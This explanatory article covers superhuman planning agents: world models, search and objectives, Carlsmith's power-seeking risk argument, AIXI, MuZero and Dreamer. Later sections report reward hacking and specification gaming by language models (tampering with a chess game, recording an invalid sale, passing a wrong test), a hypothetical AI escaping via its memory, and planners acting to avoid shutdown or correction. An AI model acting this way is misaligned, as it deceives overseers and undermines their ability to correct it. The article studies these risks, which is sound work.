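# Superhuman planning agents: what they are and why they are central to the AI risk debate

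## What is a superhuman planning agent?

A planning agent is an AI system that chooses a course of action by using a model of the world to predict which one will lead to a preferred outcome. A superhuman planning agent does this better than any person. The strongest chess programs already do, but only within chess. Researchers who worry about AI escaping human control usually mean a much broader system, one that could plan across science, business, politics and computer security as a chess program plans across a game. Many of their arguments concern this type of system and have little bearing on, say, a program that translates text.

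### The three parts of a planner

Planning a trip involves all the parts of a planner. Suppose someone in New York needs to be in San Francisco by Friday evening. She knows roughly how long the drive to the airport takes, what a ticket costs and what happens to passengers who reach the gate late. This knowledge is her world model, the part of a planner that predicts what will happen if it takes a given action. She then searches for a plan by considering some options (a direct flight, a cheaper one with a change in Denver, a train), predicting how each would turn out and keeping the best one she finds. To rank the options she needs an objective, which in her case is to arrive on time without spending too much.

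A traveller's plan may be a fixed list of steps, but a careful traveller's plan has branches. If the airline cancels the morning flight, she takes the evening one; if that is full, she calls ahead and flies on Saturday. A policy is a rule that specifies what to do in each situation that may arise, and a fixed plan is the simplest kind.

Planners also differ in how far they look ahead. The AI textbook chapter *Agent Design Space* (artint.info) calls an agent that looks only one step ahead greedy or myopic. Other planners look ahead a fixed number of stages, like a doctor who has time for one test before treatment, and some plan on running forever, like the module that keeps a legged robot stable. The traveller falls in between, because she may not know how many steps the journey will take but plans only as far as San Francisco. In the debate about AI risk, "horizon" usually means how far into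 the future outcomes still count towards the agent's objective.

Each part can go wrong, or simply differ, while the others stay the same. A traveller who believes the airport is twenty minutes away, when it is an hour away, will miss a well-chosen flight. A traveller who never thinks of the train cannot choose it. Two travellers with the same knowledge and the same candidate plans will buy different tickets if one cares about money and the other about time.

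Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put great weight on that last possibility in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that two systems that become very good at predicting the colour of the sky outside a window will make similar predictions, because there is only one sky to check them against, whereas two that become very good at steering events may steer towards quite different ends, as skilled generals on opposite sides of a war do. On this account, more data and computing power may well correct a system's faulty world model, but nothing comparable moves its objective towards the one its designers wanted.

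Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence itself as prediction plus steering. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that this definition assumes their conclusion, since it makes any sufficiently intelligent system a world-shaping agent by definition. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps predicts commute times without driving anyone's car. The objection has force against a definition of intelligence, but it does not apply to the narrower term "planning agent", which refers to one type of system and leaves open whether advanced AI will be of that type.

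### Two definitions from the risk literature

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, speaks of "agentic planning". A system engages in it when it makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, relying on models of the world. His standard cases are human ones: taking a trip from New York to San Francisco, working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down, designing a component for a particle collider. He describes this kind of thinking in two parts:

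- (a) The system uses a model of the world that represents how actions, outputs or policies cause outcomes.
- (b) It selects the actions, outputs or policies whose outcomes rate highly by its criteria, which may be quite complicated.

Part (a) is the world model. Part (b) takes in both the search and the objective.

Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an unsigned entry in an online reference work on the theory of advanced AI, gives a similar definition. Carlsmith believes that Yudkowsky wrote it. A consequentialist system does X because it forecasts that X will lead to a preferred outcome Y. For example, someone might go to the airport because they expect that doing so will get them to Oxford. The term refers to reasoning from ends to means, not to the moral theory of the same name.

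Arbital also lists the assumptions behind this "because", using a hypothetical AI whose only objective is to produce paperclips. Suppose someone predicts that this AI will improve its own abilities if it gets the chance. The prediction assumes that the AI can forecast the results of improving itself and of not doing so, that it forecasts more paperclips if it improves itself, that it ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips in them, and that it outputs the action with the higher forecast. If any of these assumptions is false, the prediction no longer follows. For example, an AI with no idea what self-improvement would do has no paperclip-related reason to choose it.

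The two definitions differ mainly in how much formal structure they require. Arbital holds that a coherent agent needs a utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical value. Forecasts are uncertain, and a ranking alone would not let the agent weigh a likely modest result against an unlikely excellent one. Carlsmith does not require that the system be usefully described as maximising expected utility, the average of those values weighted by their probabilities. Nor does he require an explicit objective function, a formula inside the system that scores outcomes. On his definition, the objectives need not be simple, long-term or the same in all circumstances. The system need not plan all the time, and it may have no objective until it is given a task. It may consist of many interacting parts, none of them a planner, and a system that can only answer questions may still count.

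The definition is broad, so the lack of a written formula for its goals does not show that a neural network doesn't plan. A system that plans one short task and then stops also meets the definition, so we can conclude very little about how dangerous a system is from that alone.

People dispute whether even humans "actually" do (a) and (b). For Carlsmith, a system qualifies if its behaviour is close enough to (a) and (b), at some level of description, to justify predicting it as if the system did exactly that. When an airline cancels the traveller's flight, anyone who knows where she is going can predict that she will look for another flight, without knowing how her brain stores the timetable. A system therefore doesn't need to use any particular algorithm to qualify. Carlsmith admits that this leaves the boundary vague. Pulling a hand from a hot stove is a reflex, and much of daily life may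 be more like that than like planning a trip, yet all complex thought breaks down into simple steps that look like reflexes. He considers unclear thinking about such abstractions one of the most likely ways for arguments of this kind to mislead.

Being able to plan is also different from acting on a plan. A large language model, which learns from human text to predict what comes next, may write a decent business plan on request. But Carlsmith (2025), in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, points out that such a model does not choose its words by predicting their effects and comparing the results. He is concerned with behaviour that a planning process drives. He also requires coherence over time, because a plan matters only if the system's later behaviour carries it out. People often fail to follow through too, as when they resolve to go to the gym every day and then do not.

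### Systems that only look purposeful

People readily say that a thermostat is "trying" to keep a house at a steady temperature. Carlsmith prefers the word "planning" partly because it is harder to use this loosely. A simple thermostat compares a reading with a setting and switches the heating on or off, without predicting how the room's temperature will change. Balls rolling down hills and forest fires don't plan either. But a forest fire brings about the same sort of result fairly reliably from many starting points, so a definition based only on reliable results would have to include it.

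Natural selection is harder to classify. It has produced spiders that weave webs, roughly speaking, because webs catch prey. But natural selection contains no model and makes no forecasts; it preserves traits that led to reproduction in the past. Arbital calls such systems pseudoconsequentialist. The label can also fit a program that has learned the video game Pong by reinforcement learning, in which rewards strengthen the actions that came before them. The program may simply repeat actions that were rewarded before, without representing what would happen if it moved the paddle.

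Kuperwajs (2026) defines planning as making a decision by mentally simulating the future, and distinguishes two kinds of reinforcement learning accordingly. A model-based learner learns a model of how its environment works and uses it to plan, while a model-free learner learns the association between actions and rewards through repetition, without using such a model.

A planner and a well-trained habit can produce identical behaviour while the surroundings stay the same, but the difference shows when something changes. Natural selection did not respond at once when humans began to use birth control, because it had shaped human genes in an environment without contraception. A rat that has learned only a series of turns will struggle if someone moves a wall in the maze, whereas a rat that knows the maze's layout can work out another route. Success at a familiar task is therefore weak evidence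 of planning, and success after an unfamiliar change is considerably better evidence.

Carlsmith considers MuZero a clear case of a planning agent. This DeepMind program learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves. He also counts the earlier Go program AlphaGo and, as he understands them, various self-driving cars. He was unsure about AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft. It executes complex strategies over long stretches of play, but he could not tell to what extent it represents the distant consequences of its moves.

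### What "superhuman" adds

"Superhuman" means better than people in a particular domain. Nothing can be superhuman at tic-tac-toe, because people can already play it perfectly. Chess still has room for better play than people manage, and the program Stockfish beats human opponents whatever moves they find. Someone watching can be more confident that Stockfish will win than about any particular move in the game.

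Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* argues that in a rich domain, where further search keeps finding better solutions, people should expect a superhuman planning agent to produce plans they did not think of. The agent considers possibilities, or whole classes of them, that no human considered. If it also knows facts about the domain that people lack, they may fail to recognise its plan as a solution even after seeing it. Arbital compares this to an eleventh-century reader looking at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner.

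Arbital uses the term cross-domain consequentialism for the ability to make plans that combine knowledge from different domains. A bee can build a hive and a beaver can build a dam, but neither can study the other's work and build a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure. Humans combine domains routinely. In Arbital's example, someone makes a chess move to win a game, wins the tournament, rents a car with the prize money, and drives to the supermarket for milk. Each step draws on a different body of knowledge, so a planner can find the whole plan only if its world model covers them all. A program that knows only Go lacks this ability, even if it beats every human player.

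### From planner to the risk argument

Carlsmith adds two properties to agentic planning. The first is advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done well, give significant power in today's world. His examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The system need not match people at everything, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together. He deliberately sets this bar low and accepts that some systems above it would pose no great threat on their own.

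The second is strategic awareness. The system plans using a world model broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. As a rough check, it could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo doesn't qualify because it models only the game of Go. Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness* describes a similar model, in which the system knows that it is an AI, that it runs on a computer, and that its programmers have beliefs and goals of their own. Without this knowledge, a planner couldn't work out that being turned off would affect its objective.

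Carlsmith calls a system with all three properties an APS system, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". His argument has six steps, each of which assumes the ones before it. First, it will become possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070. Second, people will have strong incentives to build them. Third, it will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that sometimes would but still look attractive enough to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems will seek power with severe effects, for example causing more than a trillion dollars of damage in total. The main reason to expect this is instrumental convergence, the claim that the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and staying in operation, help achieve many different objectives. Fifth, some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all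 of humanity. Sixth, this will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith gave the first step a probability of about 65% and the whole chain about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10%.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a much stronger claim, that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". David Thorstad doubts the argument, and in *What power seeking theorems do not show* he challenges the mathematical results offered in support of it.

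## How does such a system get from a goal to a plan?

A planner usually compares plans by scoring each one on how much of the desired outcome the world model predicts that plan would produce. The scores are only as accurate as the model, and there are usually far too many plans to check.

### States, actions and values

Researchers usually describe a planning problem as a Markov decision process. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a mathematical study of planners with faulty models, defines one by these parts:

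- A set of states, which are the situations the world can be in, with a starting state (or probabilities over several).
- A set of actions.
- A transition model, which gives the probability of each possible next state once the agent takes a given action in a given state. This is the world model in mathematical form.
- A reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state and so expresses the objective.
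- A discount factor, written γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward that arrives two steps from now counts for γ² of its face value, and later rewards count for less still.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there.

A policy, written π, gives an action for each state, or a probability for each action. Its value is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it follows the policy:

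J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on. E is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. To calculate it, one starts in the initial state, lets the policy choose an action, uses the transition model to find the possible next states, and repeats the process from each of them. Planning means searching for the policy with the highest value.

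The discount factor γ sets the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

### A workshop with ten days

Suppose a planner runs a small workshop, and its objective is to make as many units as possible in 10 days. The workshop has one machine, which makes 10 units a day, and room for a second, identical one. Acquiring the second machine takes two days, during which the workshop makes nothing. A state consists of the number of machines and the number of days left. Each day the planner can either make units or start acquiring the second machine. Nothing is uncertain, and a unit made on the last day counts as much as one made on the first, so the value of a policy is its total output.

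Working for all ten days at 10 units a day yields 100 units. Acquiring the second machine first yields nothing for two days and then 20 units a day for eight days, which makes 160. Each day of delay in acquiring it lowers that total by 10 units. The planner's search compares these totals, so it acquires the machine at once. Its objective mentions only units, and nobody gave it the goal of owning a second machine.

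Which plan yields more depends on the number of days available, H. Working throughout yields 10H and acquiring first yields 20(H − 2), so acquiring first yields more only if H is greater than 4.

| Days available | Work throughout | Acquire first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 50 | 60 |
| 10 | 100 | 160 |

### What happens when the model is wrong

Suppose the second machine is worn out and adds 2 units a day, while the planner's model still has it adding 10. The planner makes the same choice. It loses two days and then makes 12 units a day for eight days, 96 in all. That is 64 fewer than it predicted and 4 fewer than it would have made by ignoring the second machine.

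The planner can also underestimate the machine. If the machine would add 10 units but the model has it adding 2, the planner forecasts 96 for acquiring it and 100 for carrying on, so it carries on and makes exactly 100. It has missed out on 60 units, but nothing in its results reveals the mistake because its forecast came true. Planners discover their overestimates by acting on them, but they tend to leave their underestimates untested.

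A wider search makes the overestimates larger. Suppose three plans are all worth zero, and the planner's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With 100 such plans, the highest averages about 2.5. Smith and Winkler (2006) proved the general result for decision analysis in *The optimizer's curse*. Even if value estimates are unbiased, anyone who takes them at face value and picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated. The usual remedy is to lower each estimate according to how unreliable it is.

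A plan can yield less than the model predicted and still be the best choice. If the second machine really added 5 units a day, the plan would yield 120 units instead of the predicted 160, but it would still be the right plan. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* deals with the worse case, in which the model's error reverses a ranking. It calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. In the workshop with the worn-out machine, for example, acquiring comes out 60 units ahead of working in the model but 4 units behind in reality.

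The paper proves that such reversals are almost unavoidable when the set of policies is large enough, for example when the agent can vary the probability of each action continuously. Unless the model gives every policy the same score, it either ranks all the policies exactly as they rank in reality or reverses at least one pair. The same is true among only the policies that are close to the best. The theorem covers worlds with finitely many states and actions, and it doesn't show that the reversal is large or that a planner will encounter it.

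The paper derives a "safe horizon", the longest effective horizon at which no reversal can be larger than the designer is willing to tolerate. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and the designer tolerates reversals of up to one unit of reward, the safe horizon is 1 + 1/√δ steps, where δ is the model's largest error in predicting the next state, measured as a difference in probability. Making the model a hundred times as accurate, by reducing δ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, lengthens the safe horizon only about ninefold, from 11 steps to 101.

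Errors compound because the model bases its prediction for each step on its prediction for the one before, carrying over earlier mistakes and adding new ones. If a model has a 99% chance of being right at each step, independently of the others, it has only about a 37% chance of getting 100 steps in a row right. This is a problem for plans like acquiring the machine, which rely most on distant predictions because their benefits come later.

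### AIXI, the ideal that no computer can run

The workshop planner relied on a single model. It could have used two, one in which the machine adds 10 units a day and one in which it adds 2. If it gave them equal probability, it would value the purchase at 128, the average of 160 and 96. It would still buy the machine, since 128 is more than 100, but its estimate would account for the chance that the machine adds only 2 units a day.

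AIXI takes this idea to its limit by considering every environment that a computer program could produce. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, set out the theory at length. He points out that finding the best policy is trivial in principle if one knows the environment completely and everything in it is finite, because one can examine every possible behaviour. AIXI is his answer for an agent that starts without this knowledge. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it in one line, given here with braces around whatever each maximum or sum ranges over:

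aₖ := arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The agent lives for m cycles. In each one it takes an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r. The formula gives its action in the present cycle, k, and is easiest to read from right to left:

- **Σ{q}** adds up programs. Each program q is a hypothesis about how the environment works. The sum includes only those programs that, when a universal computer runs them on the actions a₁ to aₘ, output exactly the observations and rewards in question. The observations up to now are ones the agent has really had, so a program that gets them wrong drops out. AIXI learns in this way.
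- **2^(−ℓ(q))** is the weight of each program, where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight, so simpler hypotheses count for more.
- **[rₖ + … + rₘ]** is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life.
- **Σ{oₖrₖ}** averages over what the agent might observe after acting, using the weights of the programs that predict each observation.
- **max{aₘ}**, like the other maxima in the middle of the formula, assumes that the agent will choose the best action at each later cycle. Maxima and sums alternate because the agent sees the result of one action before choosing the next. AIXI therefore plans a policy with branches rather than a fixed list of steps.
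- **arg max{aₖ}** returns the present action that leads to the highest expected total.

The weighted programs are the world model, the total reward is the objective, and the alternating maxima and sums are the search. Hutter describes this search as covering the agent's entire life.

No computer can carry out this calculation. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) showed that AIXI in its standard form is not even "limit-computable", although Hutter had called it that in 2012. If it were, a machine could produce a series of guesses that eventually settled on the right action, even if nobody could tell when it had settled. Finite computation therefore cannot approximate AIXI in its standard form.

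Hutter also designed a bounded version, AIXItl, which outperforms any other agent with the same limits on computing time t and program length l. Its own computing time is on the order of t × 2^l, and 2^l is already about 10^30 for programs of 100 bits. A much rougher approximation of AIXI has learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. AIXI is mainly used to define perfect planning in an unknown world. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses it this way, as the upper limit of an uncomputable general measure of intelligence.

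### Too many plans to check

Even a planner with a perfect model cannot check every possible plan. With 10 options at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 possible sequences. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 3,000 years, and one more step would make that 30,000. There are many more policies that branch depending on what happens.

Backward chaining is one of the oldest ways to reduce the work. The planner starts from the goal and works out what would bring it about, then what would make that possible, and so on until it reaches something it can do now. To be in San Francisco by Friday evening, the traveller from New York must be on a plane by Friday afternoon. To catch the plane she must be at the gate, and to get to the gate in time she must leave home by a certain hour. She never has to consider the thousands of things she could do on Friday that are unrelated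 to getting to the airport. The method works well when the planner knows what each step requires and the goal breaks down neatly into smaller ones.

The planner can solve the workshop problem with a similar calculation, working backward from the last day. With one machine and one day left, it can make at most 10 units. With two days left it can make 20, since a new machine would arrive too late. For each earlier day, it compares making units that day with starting the purchase, reusing the totals already worked out for later days. The two options tie when four days are left, and after about ten comparisons the planner has the best action for every state. This works because the workshop has so few states, while chess has far too many to list.

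### Searching a tree of moves

The most successful recent programs for chess and Go use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a small part of the tree of possible moves and concentrates on the most promising branches. DeepMind's AlphaZero used it to reach superhuman strength in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. AlphaZero's programmers supplied the rules, so its model of each game was perfect. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes its successor, MuZero, which had to learn the model.

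MuZero has three learned functions. The first converts the board, or the last few screens of a video game, into a set of numbers called an internal state. The second takes an internal state and a possible move and predicts the next internal state and any immediate reward. The third takes an internal state and estimates which moves are promising and how the game will turn out.

MuZero runs 800 simulations before each move in a board game. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a tree of possible moves, favouring those that the network rates highly, those that have done well in earlier simulations and those that it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, it estimates the outcome from there and uses the estimate to update the average for every move along the path. After the last simulation, the program picks its move according to how often the simulations visited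 each one. The network's move ratings keep the tree narrow, and the outcome estimates let simulations stop before the end of the game.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, without being told the rules. It also beat the best earlier program, which used no world model, in 42 of 57 Atari video games. Its model predicts only rewards, promising moves and likely outcomes. Training doesn't require the internal state to resemble the board, so the network doesn't use capacity on details that don't affect the choice of move.

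Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested letting the program search for longer. In Go they gave it up to 10 seconds a move, about a hundred times as long as in training, and the learned model did as well as a perfect one. In the Atari games, more search helped only slightly, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. They suggest that the model may have been less accurate in those games. If so, this fits the argument that extra search helps only as long as the model is accurate enough to distinguish better plans from worse ones.

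### Acting without searching

Search is slow, but a network can learn from its results. In MuZero's training loop, the network generates promising moves, the search evaluates them to find a better choice, and training then adjusts the network to generate moves closer to that choice. The next search starts from better moves and so finds even better ones.

By the end of training, the network has learned much of what the searches found. MuZero still played the Atari games well with a single simulation, which amounts to playing the move the network suggests. But the searches made a large difference during training. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a comparable network on Ms. Pac-Man by a model-free method, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

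One can do the same in the workshop by writing the results of the search on a card: "If there is one machine and more than four days are left, acquire another. Otherwise, make units." A clerk who follows the card will do exactly what the planner would have done, without predicting anything. Like any habit, the card fails when conditions change, for example if the supplier starts taking five days to deliver. A system that acts without searching may therefore owe its behaviour to a search that took place earlier. (Whether training can also produce a network that searches internally, without anyone having programmed it to, is a separate question.)

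### Training inside a learned model

The Dreamer programs, also from DeepMind, rely on this approach entirely. They learn a world model and then train a policy inside it, using predicted events instead of real ones. Much of the work has used the video game Minecraft, where a player has to gather materials and make a series of tools before reaching diamonds. This takes an experienced human about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the third version, which was the first program to find diamonds from scratch without human data. All the agents trained this way found diamonds within 100 million steps of play.

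Dreamer 4 never played the game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, gave it 2,541 hours of recorded human play and trained it in three stages:

1. The model learned to predict the next image from the previous images and the player's actions.
2. The system learned to imitate the players and to predict when they would complete a task.
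3. The policy practised inside the model. Each practice run started from a moment in the recordings, and the policy chose actions while the model predicted what they would lead to. Training then made the actions that had turned out better than expected more likely.

An extra term in the third stage kept the policy close to the behaviour it had learned from people. This reduces the risk that the policy drifts towards strange actions that succeed only in the model.

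Dreamer 4 then played the real game in 1,000 one-hour episodes. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found diamonds in 0.7%. Another agent, built on Google's image-and-text model Gemma 3, was trained only to imitate the same recordings. It made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes.

To test the world model itself, the researchers had a person play inside it and attempt 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But the model takes in only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. The agent can still learn a 20-minute task from practice runs this short, because a separate part of the network estimates the reward that will come after the run ends. The researchers also helped with the long-range part of the plan by giving the agent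 the sequence of intermediate tasks that leads to diamonds.

### Planning again after every step

A planner can also limit the effect of model errors by carrying out only the first step of its plan, observing the result and then planning again. V-JEPA 2, a system from Meta, controls a robot arm this way. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, so that it learned how scenes usually develop. They then used under 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it how the arm's movements change the camera image.

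The goal is a photograph of the desired result, such as a cup in the right place. The planner generates hundreds of random candidate actions and predicts the result of each. It compares these predictions with the photograph using the model's internal description of a scene, rather than pixel by pixel. It keeps the closest candidates, generates new ones similar to them and repeats this ten times. The robot arm then makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture and the process starts again. Planning each action takes 16 seconds, compared with four minutes for a similar planner that used Cosmos, a model that generates video.

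Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. The arm always reached the position in the photograph. It grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%. It picked up the cup and put it down in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with the box in 65%. Octo, a system that imitates recorded movements, succeeded at picking up and placing the cup in 15% of attempts and the box in 10%.

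In the speed comparison, V-JEPA 2 planned only one action ahead. It could pick up and place objects because people had in effect done the backward chaining for it by supplying two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. According to Assran and colleagues, long plans remain difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

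Later systems have made progress on both counts. In *RoboJEPA* (2026), robot arms plan from a single photograph of the final result, and larger models generally succeed more often. The model in *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which represents a scene as separate objects, succeeded in 86.1% of robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of Meta's system. Replacing only the part of V-JEPA 2.1 that predicts the effects of actions raised its success rate to 58.3%, which suggests that poor predictions caused many of its failures.

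However, replanning helps most with errors that are small or reversible. After two idle days and one day with the worn-out machine, the workshop planner can see that its forecast was wrong. It can correct its model, but it cannot get the two idle days back, so it still ends up with 96 units.

It also does not prevent the search from choosing plans that look good only because the model is wrong. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measures how often this happens to planners that, like V-JEPA 2's, refine their candidates over several rounds. In one comparison, among problems where some round of the search produced a plan that would have worked, the share in which the final plan failed ranged from 7% to 52%. In these cases, further search replaced a good plan with one that the model wrongly rated higher.

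Assran and colleagues had guarded against this by limiting each movement to about 13 centimetres, because larger movements were unusual in the training data. According to *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, limiting the actions removes only some of the bad plans. Other researchers train several models and compare their predictions, or penalise plans that lead to situations where the model is uncertain. These penalties also count against good plans that are unlike anything in the data.

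## How does it differ from ordinary software?

In most software, a programmer decides in advance what steps the program will take, whereas a planning agent receives an objective and works out the steps itself. A phone's route finder also works out its own steps, but people don't worry that it will escape human control.

A payroll program, for example, multiplies each employee's hours by an hourly rate, subtracts tax and prints a payslip. The programmer wrote each step, and an accountant can check any payslip by hand. The program doesn't predict the effects of its payslips. If a mistake in the tax rate makes half the staff resign, the program will still apply the same formula to everyone else next month.

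A route finder's programmers don't know which roads it will recommend. They give it a map, estimated travel times and a method for finding the fastest route, and it compares routes that they have never looked at. A chess engine compares moves in the same way, taking the opponent's possible replies into account. Both search, like the workshop planner. The system that worries researchers would also search, but with a model that covers people, companies, computers and its own situation.

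| | Who chooses the steps? | What does it model? | What does failure look like? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll program | The programmer, in advance | Nothing; it applies formulas | A crash, or the same wrong sum every month |
| Route finder | The program, from the roads on its map | Roads and travel times | A slow route or a closed road |
| Chess engine | The program, from the legal moves | The board and the opponent's replies | A lost game |
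| Open-world planner | The system, from any action that its model covers | People, institutions, machines and itself | A well-executed plan for the wrong outcome, possibly including steps to prevent correction |

### A wider model and more options

Suppose someone asks for the best way to avoid being late for a meeting across town. A route finder can only answer with a sequence of roads. A planner with a broader model might suggest joining by video or asking the host to start later. If its objective covered only punctuality, it might also consider setting off the fire alarm in the host's building to delay the meeting. The route finder cannot produce any of these plans because its model contains no hosts, telephones or fire alarms.

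The same task can be narrow or broad. Arbital points out that a computer can explore tic-tac-toe completely, but beating a human player is a different problem, because a program could also win by bribing or distracting the human. No matter how strong it is, a chess engine doesn't try to distract its opponent, because it models the opponent only as a source of moves.

Arbital also gives an extreme example of a plan that crosses domains. An AI might read and write its own memory in a pattern that imitates a mobile phone signal to get onto the internet. To find this plan, it would have to know that its memory can produce such signals, that there are phones nearby, that phones connect to the internet, and that the internet offers more computing power. A chess engine also reads and writes memory, but nothing in its model connects this to phones.

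A system can operate in the physical world without having a broad model of it. As Carlsmith understands self-driving cars, they combine long-range route planning, which uses a rather thin model of the world, with short-term predictions of what other road users will do. Neither would let the car predict what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

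The programmers of a payroll program can say what it will print. IBM's programmers could not predict the moves of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains that anyone who could predict each move could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted move. But the programmers still knew that it would try to win, and they were surer of the result than of its moves. Arbital names this uncertainty after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whose editor told him that nobody could write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence.

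A thought experiment shows how predicting a program's moves differs from predicting its results. An observer assigns a probability to each move that Deep Blue might make. Another program, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random according to those probabilities, so if the observer gives a move a 5% chance, RandomBlue plays it 5% of the time. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but he should expect Deep Blue to do much better over a whole game.

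The observer should also react differently to surprising moves from Deep Blue and RandomBlue. Deep Blue plays the move its search rates highest, so a move he didn't expect suggests that the search found something he missed. A surprising move from RandomBlue is probably just a bad one.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems that surprised their makers, and several fit this pattern. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a type of move on the fifth line of the board that Go players learn to play only on the third or fourth. Some thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped win the game. In 2017 the poker program Libratus sometimes bet about $10,000 when the pot held only $100 or $200. Strong players had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad players. Libratus beat them by a wide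 margin, even though at the end of each day its makers showed them every hand it had held.

This reasoning doesn't apply in a domain as simple as tic-tac-toe. It also assumes that the planner is stronger and that the observer knows the planner's goal. In chess, a long record of wins supports the first assumption and the rules settle the second. A new planner in the open world would have neither a record of wins nor rules that define its goal. If it produced a surprising plan, observers could not tell from the surprise alone whether the plan was better than people realised or looked good only because the planner's model was wrong.

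### Means that nobody intended

If a designer specifies only the goal, the system may reach it in a way that satisfies the wording but not the intention. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. Sometimes the reward is poorly chosen. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter might hide things under the table. In other cases the reward is reasonable, but a bug or a missing rule lets the system earn it without doing the task.

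A language model that plays chess through a computer has options that a chess engine lacks. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told language models to beat a strong chess engine. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, tampered with the game instead of trying to win it on the board. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, describe that study as a single toy setting and test models in eight, including these:

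- A sales assistant is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter, and can reach it only by recording an invalid sale.
- A programmer has to write code that passes a set of tests, one of which expects a wrong answer.
- An email assistant decides which messages its user should read. One of them recommends replacing it with a better assistant.

Every leading model the researchers tested gamed its task at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and two Claude models from 2025 least often. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. This training raised the rate of gaming in every pair, by 32% to 170%. Part of the increase may come from greater ability, because some of the earlier models were not capable enough to get far in the harder tasks, let alone cheat at them.

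When the researchers told the models not to use the specific trick, the rate of gaming fell for every model except one, which already rarely gamed its tasks. The rate dropped almost to zero in the sales task but much less in the coding tasks. Outside a test, a designer would often not know which trick to forbid.

These results show that models find unintended ways to reach a goal, but not that they find them by planning. The two Claude models gamed their tasks at least as often with reasoning off as with it on. Some of the behaviour may therefore be a habit that training rewarded, like the moves of the Pong program.

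### Blocking one route

Forbidding a harmful plan may not prevent the harm, because the planner may choose another plan that causes it too. Suppose the owner of the workshop forbids the planner to buy a second machine because the floor is too weak to hold one. The planner could instead lease a machine, which would take three days to arrange, one more than buying. Leasing would yield 140 units in ten days, less than the 160 from buying but more than the 100 from working with one machine. The planner therefore leases a machine, and the floor gives way.

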